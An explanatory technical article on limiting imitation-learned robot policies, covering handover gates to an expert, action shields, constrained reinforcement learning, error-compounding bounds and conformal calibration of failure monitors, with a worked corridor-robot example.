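# Limiting imitation-learned robot policies: handover to an expert, shielding and safety in the reward

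## Why imitation policies need limits, and where a limit can act

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. A learning algorithm then fits a controller that reproduces those commands. Roboticists call any rule that turns sensor readings into commands a policy, so a controller built this way is an imitation policy. Engineers do not have to describe good behaviour in equations. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, imitation learning has produced the most compelling results in general-purpose robot manipulation so far.

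The weakness of imitation learning is that demonstrations cover only the situations a competent person passed through, and competent people mostly stay out of trouble. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model meets in use and those in its training data. When it occurs, the policy still outputs a command, which may be a bad one. This matters more on a physical machine than in software. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can break things or strand the robot somewhere its original plan no longer works.

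Engineers limit an imitation-learned policy in three main ways. They can hand control to an expert, either a human operator or a trusted automatic controller, when a monitor signals trouble. They can add a shield, which checks actions at runtime and replaces or corrects unsafe ones. Or they can train the policy with a penalty for each unsafe event.

### Behaviour cloning and its large descendants

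The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which splits every demonstration into pairs of an observation o and the action a that followed it, then picks the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning. The formula has no term for collisions, so a steering error of two centimetres beside a wall counts no more than the same error in open space.

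Most current policies predict a chunk of several future actions from a single observation, and execute part or all of it before computing a new one. The robot therefore acts on outdated information during a chunk.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large imitation policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces their breakthrough to Google's RT-2 (July 2023), a multimodal language model trained to output robot actions directly. The π0 family, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a pretrained vision-language model to a smaller network that generates chunks of continuous motion. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, is still a common starting point. The entry to a simulated housework contest described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) builds on π0.5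 but sends 14 tasks to an agent based on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra.

Such models are also becoming easier to buy. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service through which companies upload their data, fine-tune a model and run it from the firm's servers. These customers will probably find it easier to add a limit that works from outside the model than one that requires retraining it.

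Agia reports that VLAs remain sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting and to the wording of the instruction. Designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures.

### How small errors compound

A cloned policy that is nearly always right on the expert's own states can still do badly over a long task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and write J for the expected total cost. Then

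J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square comes from a worst case in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake, because no demonstration covered any of the states that follow. A first mistake at step t has a probability of about ε and spoils the remaining T − t steps. Summing over all t gives roughly T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

With ε at 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps it reaches 1,000, the maximum possible cost, so it no longer limits the cost. The bound is tight in the sense that some tasks show quadratic growth, though in many the cost grows more slowly.

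Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a racing game whose track floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A policy cloned from a human driver kept falling, and more laps of human driving did not help. The laps were nearly all alike, and none included a recovery from the edge.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. That policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains the policy on the whole dataset and repeats. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

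DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on states the learned policies visit. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a single wrong action is irreversible, as in the accidents that most worry safety engineers, and the bound then grows with T² again.

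DAgger also has to let a partly trained policy drive. A racing game puts the kart back on the track after each fall, but a real robot may not be able to recover from a failure. SafeDAgger, a later variant, adds a rule for when the expert should take over.

Later work revised the quadratic estimate of error growth in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that error need grow only linearly with task length when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and the class of candidate policies contains the expert. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training brings no improvement in general without further assumptions about the policy class. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found a much worse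 result for robots. If the imitation policy is smooth and deterministic, its error can grow exponentially with task length, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

The disagreement depends on what "matching the expert" means. The favourable theorem relies on a strict measure of agreement between policy and expert. A learner can achieve that agreement when choosing among a few buttons, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that it cannot when the expert is deterministic and its actions are real numbers, such as joint velocities. Their exponential growth comes from a deliberately constructed worst case, however, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length on a simulated walking robot.

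Chunking helps in practice. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.9% for policies that predict one action at a time and 89.2% for policies that predict chunks of actions. On the smaller Libero-10 set, the rate rose from 19.8% to 88.7%. Policies that predicted single actions from an older observation reached 94.0% on Libero-90. The researchers explain these gains partly by the smaller accumulated error in earlier observations. Even at a success rate of 89%, about one trial in nine fails, and the rate does not show whether those failures were harmless.

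### Where each limit enters the control loop

A robot runs in a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, the policy proposes an action, a low-level controller turns the action into motor commands, the body moves, and the sensors measure the result. The three limits act at different points in this loop.

At each moment, a handover gate sends either the policy's action or the expert's to the motors, usually by comparing a monitor score with a threshold. The monitor score is a number computed during execution that is meant to rise when the policy is about to fail. After the gate switches to the expert, safety depends on how early the switch came and on what the expert can still do.

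A shield leaves the policy in control but checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors. It lets acceptable actions through and replaces the others with a nearby safe action or a fallback such as braking to a stop. To do this, it needs some way to predict where an action leads, which neither the gate nor the policy strictly requires.

A safety cost changes the policy before deployment. During training, the algorithm assigns a cost to each unsafe event, separately from the task reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce that cost. Constrained reinforcement learning, the best-known version, maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a set limit. The deployed control loop needs no extra component, which reduces computation and delay, but nothing stops a bad action from reaching the motors in a situation the training missed.

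Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish constraining a policy from filtering its individual actions. They add that a filter can make the combined system safe without finding the best policy under the constraint. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in their robot manipulation survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, classify shields and human handover as execution-time safety and constrained policies as policy-time safety. They judge that the evidence for policy-time safety is limited and that methods that intervene when uncertainty rises are immature.

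### Three kinds of safety claim

In this literature, "safe" has at least three different meanings, and a method that is safe in one sense may not be safe in the others.

**A limit on average cost** keeps the expected total safety cost of a trial below a budget d. The average is over many trials, so a single trial may go far over budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this explicitly. The phrase "high probability" in its theorem can mislead, because it refers to the chance that training produces a policy whose average cost is within budget, not the chance that a given trial is safe.

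A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much damage can vary between episodes when only the average is limited. At each step, a policy either takes an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or stops. If average damage per episode is limited to 5, the best policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. It does no damage in one episode out of six, and more than double the limit in about 13% of episodes.

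**A limit on the probability of failure per trial.** Under this limit, the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at least once during a trial is at most δ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate this probability to average cost by the inequality that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An average below 0.01 unsafe steps per trial therefore guarantees a failure probability below 1%.

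The reverse does not hold. Suppose one robot enters a forbidden zone in one trial out of 100 and stays for 200 steps, while another enters it for two steps in every trial. Both average two unsafe steps per trial, but the first fails in 1% of trials and the second in all of them.

It also matters whether a stated probability applies to a trial or to a step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint for each time step. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9% at every step, and the steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a violation only 37% of the time.

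**No failure from any allowed starting state.** This is the strongest claim: the robot never enters an unsafe state from any start on a stated list, under any disturbance within stated limits. The list must exclude states from which no controller can prevent failure, such as moving at full speed a hand's width from a wall. Shield designers handle this with a safe set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the robot inside the set and clear of failure. The claim is a theorem about a model of the robot, and as Kim and colleagues note, it no longer applies where the real robot departs from the model's assumptions.

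Constrained reinforcement learning most often aims to support the average-cost claim, and shields with a known model aim to support the claim about all starting states. Gates are harder to classify because their thresholds often come with a statistical statement that may concern collisions or only alarms.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Many robot experiments offer only a count of trials, with no theorem, and a small count proves little. If the true collision rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 trials, this chance is 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. A robot that collides in about one trial in seven would therefore complete 20 trials without a collision about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, 20 collision-free trials rule out only collision rates above about 0.14.

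| Trials, all without a collision | Highest collision rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With more trials and no collisions, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. One collision in 20 trials raises it from 14% to about 22%.

Even these figures assume that the test conditions resemble those in which the robot will be used. Twenty trials in a tidy laboratory support conclusions only about tidy laboratories. The figures also assume that the team fixed the policy before testing it. If the team instead tests five versions, each with a true collision rate of 14%, there is a 23% chance that at least one will complete its twenty trials without a collision, and the team could report only that one. No number of trials can establish the claim about all starting states, because some states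 will always remain untested.

Another problem with counting collisions is that a robot that never moves will usually score well. A more useful measure is the safe success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task with no safety violation.

### A mobile robot and an obstacle

A wheeled robot drives down a straight, level corridor at 1 m/s under an imitation policy trained only on demonstrations in the same corridor when it was empty. A crate now blocks the full width of the robot's path, 1.2 m ahead of its front bumper. The brakes can slow the robot at 2 m/s², but the policy's next command is to continue at 1 m/s.

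## How a robot decides to hand over control

The robot in the corridor needs to stop, but its policy is about to command it to continue at 1 m/s. A handover gate can prevent the collision only if its monitor score rises while the crate is still far enough away for the robot to stop. Designers cannot directly measure whether a policy is about to fail, so they use scores that they hope correlate with failure. Some scores estimate how far the policy's action is from the one the expert would choose. Others measure how much several copies of the policy differ, how unusual the camera image is, or how likely the robot is to finish its task.

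### Predicting disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, whose approach later methods followed. Unlike plain DAgger, SafeDAgger hands control to the expert when the policy seems unreliable, and collects labels only in those states.

The policy π drives a simulated car from the image of a front camera. It outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a yes-or-no brake command. Write s for the true state of the road and traffic, φ(s) for the camera image and π* for the expert. The policy's deviation from the expert is

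ε = ‖π(φ(s)) − π*(s)‖²,

the squared difference between their actions. If ε is at most a threshold τ, the state counts as safe for the policy.

Computing ε takes the expert's action, and a gate that consults the expert at every step saves the expert no work. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network to predict from the camera image whether ε exceeds τ. They let the expert drive to collect a separate set of images, compared the two actions on each, and gave the image a label y of 1 if ε ≤ τ and 0 otherwise. If c is the classifier's estimated probability that y = 1, training minimises the average of

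−y log c − (1 − y) log(1 − c).

This loss is near zero when the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The classifier takes its input from the policy network's last convolutional layer, so the gate cannot react to anything that layer does not represent.

At every time step, the policy drives if the classifier outputs 1, and the expert drives if it outputs 0. Training then repeats four steps:

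1. The policy and the expert drive under this switching rule.
2. The algorithm keeps only the states that the classifier rejected, and labels them with the expert's actions.
3. It adds them to the dataset and retrains the policy on everything collected so far.
4. It retrains the classifier, because the new policy deviates from the expert in different places.

Step 2 saves labels, but when the classifier wrongly accepts a state, the algorithm discards that state and the expert never labels it. The loop corrects needless alarms directly, but it can correct a missed alarm only if similar states appear among the rejected ones.

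Zhang and Cho ran the test in the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. They set the threshold τ at 0.0025, which allows a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range. At that threshold, 77.70% of the initial training examples counted as safe. They chose τ to reject roughly a fifth of the examples, rather than basing it on a measurement of how much steering error causes a crash.

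The cloned policy could not drive the test tracks reliably by itself. With the gate, it drove perfectly, and the expert was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of retraining, the policy also drove perfectly alone. These rounds added 70,000 labelled examples in total, whereas ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 labels from the expert in a single round.

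Several things made this test easy. The expert was a rule-based driver that read the true state from the simulator, including the distances to the cars ahead, while the policy had only the camera image. The expert's commands could also take effect at the next control update, within a thirtieth of a second, whereas a person needs time to notice a request and take in the traffic. In one additional run, the classifier learned to predict deviation one second ahead. Zhang and Cho report a similar trend but no figures.

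The definition of ε also left out braking and used only the steering angle, so a policy that holds its lane while closing on a stopped car has no deviation. The classifier might still reject such a state, because sample images suggest that it reacted mainly to other cars and sharp curves, but its training labels did not require it to.

### Disagreement among copies of the policy

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that the same deviation can be harmless in open space and dangerous beside a wall. A single fixed threshold τ on deviation is therefore too strict far from danger and too lax near it.

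A better gate would tighten as the robot approached danger, but for that it would need to know where the danger is. EnsembleDAgger uses familiarity as a substitute. It trains several networks on the same data. In states close to the training examples, the networks have all fitted the same labels and output similar actions. Elsewhere nothing ties them together, and their outputs spread out. The policy may act only if

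‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the networks' actions, a* is the expert's action and χ is a second threshold. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert has to provide an action at every time step, so the full rule suits training better than deployment.

The doubt rule depends on experts keeping away from danger, so that their demonstrations contain few states near it. It also depends on the networks disagreeing in those states, so that their disagreement can serve as a warning.

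To compare the two rules, Menda and colleagues used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. They adjusted the thresholds so that each rule let the policy act in the same share of possible states. Under the doubt rule, the states where the policy could act clustered around the labelled examples. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered and included dangerous states where the policy and the expert output the same torque by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training, but that experiment did not define unsafe states, so it provides little evidence about safety.

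Menda and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar state can be unsafe at bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger to do the task. If every demonstration goes through a narrow doorway, the networks' outputs will be similar there, yet an error of a few centimetres will still cause a collision. The doubt rule alone does not limit how far the policy may depart from the expert there.

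They also had no method for choosing the thresholds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, took one from human behaviour. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive, takes over on seeing danger and keeps control until handing it back. Only the person's recovery driving enters the training set. At each takeover, the system also records the ensemble's doubt,

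d = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The formula combines the variances of the separate action components, here steering and speed, into one number. The doubt threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the recorded values, because the later takeovers involve policies closest to the finished one.

Kelly and colleagues then tested the finished policy in simulation on a two-lane road with stationary cars, starting it from states below and above the doubt threshold. From states below the threshold, it collided 0.6 times per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From states above it, the rates were 7.5 and 12.1. Doubt therefore helped predict danger in this task, but even from states below the threshold the policy collided about once every 1.6 km.

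Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching to future work. An automatic switch based on it would not have triggered at some of the moments when the human took over, because the threshold is the mean of the values recorded at those moments and some of them must lie below it.

### Predicting that the task will fail

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither novelty nor disagreement with the expert shows how much precision a situation requires. For example, a feeding robot often brings a utensil close to a person's mouth, so the situation is familiar, but small errors matter. A gripper crossing empty space can deviate far from the expert's action without causing harm.

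ThriftyDAgger measures novelty as the variance of an ensemble's actions, averaged over the action's components. It also estimates whether the robot will reach its goal. A learned function Q(s, a) approximates the average of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Runs that never reach the goal count as zero. The risk of a state is 1 − Q.

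This risk also depends on the distance to the goal, so it is not quite a probability of failure. With γ at 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, even if success is certain.

The expert takes over if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The policy regains control only when its action is close to the expert's and its risk is below a second, stricter threshold, which keeps control from switching back and forth. Users specify what share of time steps may trigger a request, for instance 1%, and the algorithm picks the novelty and risk thresholds that only 1% of previously visited states exceed. This limits the operator's workload, but a poor policy will trigger requests about as often as a good one.

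Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a ring over a peg. Policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. When the robot could call for help during execution, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and SafeDAgger in 17. ThriftyDAgger's successes fell to 12 without the novelty score and to 18 without the risk score, so the novelty score seems to have contributed more to the successes with help. Succeeding in all 20 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 14% for ThriftyDAgger.

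In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisors were interrupted an average of 7.9 times per session, compared with 22.1 for SafeDAgger, and the robots completed three times as many tasks.

A more recent gate, from *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), predicts failure from the camera video and the instruction, without using the policy's internals. A pretrained vision-language model takes these inputs and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate then computes the rank correlation between these estimates and time, which is +1 if progress rises steadily, −1 if it falls steadily and near 0 if it has no clear trend. The gate calls the expert if progress falls by more than a set amount over a short window, or if it stops rising over a longer one.

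On four tasks from Libero-10, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest in a comparison that included ThriftyDAgger. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. The gate also works without retraining when the policy changes. But late alarms count as much as early ones in balanced accuracy, so Li and colleagues had to report timing separately. A gate that triggers when progress falls will usually react after an object has slipped from the gripper. That may be soon enough for a marker pen, but a glass could already have broken.

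### Unfamiliar images and scattered actions

Many current policies generate actions by random sampling, so one image can produce several different plans. This makes the variance of the samples a poor guide to when the robot should hand over control. Suppose a steering command lies between −1 and 1 and a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half of the sampled commands are −1 and half are 1, their variance is 1, although each sample belongs to a clear plan. If the samples are spread evenly over the range, the policy has no clear plan, but the variance is only 1/3.

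Entropy, which measures how evenly the samples spread over the possible values, ranks the two cases correctly. With ten equal bins, it is ln 2 (about 0.69) for the two-sided case and ln 10 (about 2.30) for the even spread.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a monitor called FIPER. At each decision, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks. For every future step in the chunk, it sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes their entropy. It then adds up these entropies to get the action-chunk entropy.

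FIPER's other score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. It uses two small networks that both receive the policy's internal encoding of the image, O. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor f learns to copy g's output on images from successful runs. The novelty score is

‖f(O) − g(O)‖₂,

which is small for familiar images and tends to be large for new ones, where f has had no practice at copying g. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions, so that one odd image does not set off an alarm.

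The alarm sounds only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set these thresholds from successful runs using conformal calibration, a statistical method for limiting false alarms. They require both sums to be high because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can briefly scatter during a successful run.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, altering objects and positions to provoke failures. With the best-performing settings, it flagged 91% of the failed runs but also 35% of the successful ones. Its correct alarms came, on average, after 30% of the maximum run length. When either of its two scores alone could trigger the alarm, FIPER flagged every failed run but also 95% of the successful ones. They suggest using this version, with a more conservative threshold, where a failure could injure someone. They tested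 only policies trained for a single task and left large VLAs to future work.

The choice of signal also affects when the robot requests a handover. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, observe that unfamiliar input can appear before the robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after it has made a wrong move. In vision-language-action models (VLAs), they monitor the features passed from the vision-language model to the action generator and measure how far these depart from the main patterns in successful demonstrations.

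The gate then adjusts its threshold after each handover. If the expert's first movement reverses what the robot was doing, the threshold falls so that the next alarm comes earlier. If the policy would have acted as the expert did, the threshold rises. This adjustment is meant to collect useful training data. Where a late handover could hurt someone, raising the threshold after each agreement looks like a bad idea, because a policy can agree with the expert for a long time before it reaches a situation where a mistake would cause harm.

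### When uncertainty misses danger

Gates based on novelty or ensemble variance rely on uncertainty rising with danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a driving example where this relationship fails. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human judged that the policy needed help, but the ensemble's variance gave no warning of the safety violation. At another point, the variance triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy was steering through correctly.

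Following another car is an ordinary situation, so the networks can produce nearly the same response even when it is wrong, which explains the missed violation. Two illustrative runs do not show how often this happens, but they do show that low variance does not prove safety.

Cai and colleagues propose a gate that learns when the expert would intervene. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism trains a function Q_I(s, a) on states where the expert has acted. Its target is −1 for the expert's own action. For the policy's action it is +1, but only if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a tolerance. The first part of the training loss is therefore the average of

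(Q_I(s, a_expert) + 1)² + f · (Q_I(s, a_policy) − 1)²,

where f is 1 if the difference exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise. A second part of the loss passes high values back to the states that come before them, which lets the gate react before the disagreement itself occurs. The expert takes over when Q_I for the policy's action exceeds the level that 95% of the states previously visited under the policy's control stay below. As the policy learns to match the expert, fewer of its actions receive the +1 target, and requests become rarer.

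Cai and colleagues trained each method with 2,000 steps of expert involvement in the MetaDrive simulator, then tested the resulting policy without the expert. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism reached a success rate of 82%, against 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. Without the forward-looking part of its training loss, it reached only 57%. These figures show that the mechanism handed over control at moments that were useful for training, but they do not measure how many accidents it would prevent in use. The experts in these trials were neural networks standing in for people. The driving expert itself succeeded only 84% of the time, so a policy that matched it perfectly would still fail in about one run in six.

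*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared how much each alteration to the starting images changed uncertainty scores with how much it reduced task success. Three scores tracked the loss of success fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. But mild image noise raised some of them with no observed loss of success.

### Disagreement, task failure and physical danger

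Much of the confusion about gates, the rules that decide when a robot hands over control, comes from treating three quantities as one. Disagreement with the expert is the difference between the robot's action and the expert's at a given moment. Expected task failure is the probability that the robot will not finish the task. Physical danger is the probability that it will hurt someone or break something.

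Disagreement with the expert, task failure and danger can each occur without the others. The gripper in empty space departs from what the expert would do, but this is harmless. A robot that stalls in front of a shelf fails at its task, usually without danger. Agia separates such failures, in which the policy acts consistently but makes no progress, from erratic ones, in which conflicting plans can drive the robot into its surroundings. A robot can also act dangerously and still complete its task. One safety rule in the manipulation benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) requires a jar to stay on the table until its lid is closed. A robot that lifts the jar too early may spill the contents but still deliver the jar.

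A policy's success rate also doesn't reliably indicate how safe it is. *SafeManip* (2026) compared success with safety violations across policies on two sets of simulated tasks. On LIBERO, the more successful policies had far fewer violations, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation across five policies was +0.40, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few policies. A gate that predicts task failure well might therefore prevent most violations in one setting and few in another.

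The time available to hand over control also varies by policy. *MANIGUARD* found that the weakest policies broke a safety rule almost as soon as they touched an object, so an alarm would have to come before contact. Stronger policies typically broke one later. In stacking tasks, the median violation for two fine-tuned π0-family models came about a quarter of the way through the period after first contact.

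The corridor robot shows how these scores could behave when the danger is obvious to a person. Its demonstrations contain only steady driving through an empty corridor. The readings below are hypothetical but plausible.

| Monitor score | Plausible reading as the robot nears the crate |
|---|---|
| Steering deviation (SafeDAgger) | Zero, if the expert would brake without steering |
| Ensemble variance (EnsembleDAgger, HG-DAgger) | Low, if every network has learned to output the same constant speed |
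| Predicted task failure (ThriftyDAgger) | Low, if every training run reached the end of the corridor |
| Task progress (Reward-DAgger) | Rising until the impact |
| Learned intervention score (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) | Low, if the expert never had to brake during training |
| Observation novelty (FIPER) | High, if the image encoding registers the crate |
| Action-chunk entropy (FIPER) | Low, if every sampled plan continues straight ahead |

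Observation novelty is the score most likely to rise, but FIPER's standard rule would still raise no alarm because the entropy stays low. The danger depends on the distance to the crate (1.2 m here) and the robot's stopping distance (0.25 m), and none of the seven scores measures either one directly.

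## How the alarm threshold is set, and what it guarantees

Someone must choose how high a monitor's score has to be to trigger a handover. The robot keeps interrupting its operator if this threshold is too low, and failures go unnoticed if it is too high. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from the share of time steps that may trigger a request. Many recent monitors for VLAs, including FIPER, instead use conformal calibration, which has a theorem about false alarms.

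### Conformal calibration step by step

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the simplest version. The team first fixes the monitor and chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α. It then takes four steps:

1. Run the policy under normal conditions until it has completed N successful trials.
2. Note the highest monitor score in each of these trials.
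3. Sort the N values from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th value in the list as the threshold h.

During use, the gate calls the expert as soon as the score exceeds h. With 50 trials and α = 0.05, k is 48.45 rounded up to 49, so h is the second-highest of the 50 values. With fewer than 19 trials, k exceeds N, and no finite threshold can meet a 5% target.

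To prove the guarantee, suppose a new trial succeeds and is exchangeable with the calibration trials, meaning that the order of the trials carries no information. Its highest score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a joint ranking. A false alarm requires one of the top N + 1 − k places, so its probability is (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), which is never more than α. With 50 calibration trials, this probability is 2/51, or 3.9%.

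The method therefore guarantees that a new successful trial, if exchangeable with the calibration trials, triggers an alarm with probability at most α. This limit applies to the whole trial, not to each time step, because the method uses each trial's highest score.

The guarantee does not limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed trials. A monitor that produced random numbers would have the same guarantee, but at α = 0.05 it would catch only about 5% of failures if failed trials lasted about as long as successful ones.

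The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With a single set of 50 trials, the true false-alarm rate has a 28% chance of being above 5% and about a 3% chance of being above 10%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 simulated runs with thresholds calibrated this way, for targets between 10% and 50%. Even on tasks included in the calibration, the false-alarm rate met its target in only 57–71% of runs. Chance variation in the test trials probably explains part of the shortfall.

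### A constant threshold or a moving one

Many monitor scores rise and fall during a normal trial. A score might stay low while the arm crosses empty space and climb when the gripper closes on an object. A constant threshold has to lie above the usual peak, so an abnormal rise while the arm crosses empty space may not reach it.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a threshold that changes with time:

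h(t) = μ(t) + b(t),

where μ(t) is the average score of the successful calibration trials at step t and b(t) is a margin. The calibration sets the margin so that a new successful trial has a probability of at most α of crossing the curve anywhere.

A moving threshold works well only if step 80 falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every trial. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because a changed scene can alter the robot's speed. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also uses a constant threshold, because its trials varied too much in length. If a robot waited for someone to walk past, all its later scores would be compared with thresholds set for a later stage of the task.

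### What to expect from a thousand trials

Suppose a policy would succeed in 900 of 1,000 trials and fail in 100 without intervention. The team calibrates the alarm threshold with α = 0.05, and in tests the monitor catches 70% of failures.

| Outcome without a handover | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 900 successes | At most 45 expected | At least 855 expected |
| 100 failures | 70 | 30 |

The operator should expect up to 45 needless handovers, and the robot will fail 30 times without a handover. The theorem gives only the figure of 45. If the monitor caught 20% of failures instead of 70%, it would miss 80 and the guarantee would still hold.

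With 45 false alarms, 61% of all alarms would be correct. That share depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If only 10 trials in 1,000 would fail, the same monitor would produce 7 correct alarms and up to about 50 false ones, so as few as about one alarm in eight would be correct.

### Calibrating in one scene and working in another

A monitor is most useful when the robot's surroundings have changed, but new trials then no longer resemble the calibration trials. Podolinsky and colleagues found that the standard method met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs on tasks absent from the calibration trials.

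Lee and Har tested how well a monitor works after such a change. Their perturbation-based detector makes four copies of the VLA π0.5 and adds small random changes to the weights of each copy's vision-language part. The original and the copies receive the same image and starting noise. The score is the variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the last five decisions. The robot executes only the original model's actions. This gives a form of ensemble disagreement without training several large models.

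The detector's thresholds were calibrated with 50 successful trials on each of four standard sets of simulated tasks. The same thresholds were then used for 6,000 trials in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters the objects' appearance. The detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.760, so the mean of its missed-failure rate and false-alarm rate was 24%. A monitor that sampled several plans from the unaltered model averaged 0.712. The detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 across the 12 combinations of task set and change.

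Lee and Har also fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box on a real robot, then tested it with a black cup. Over 50 trials, their detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.825. A novelty score like FIPER's did better, at 0.908, perhaps because unfamiliar images are a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task.

The detector needs tuning, although it needs no training. Lee and Har chose the size of the weight changes using 20 successful and 10 failed trials with the green cup. They compared settings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. The best setting reached 0.75, while one three times as large reached 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

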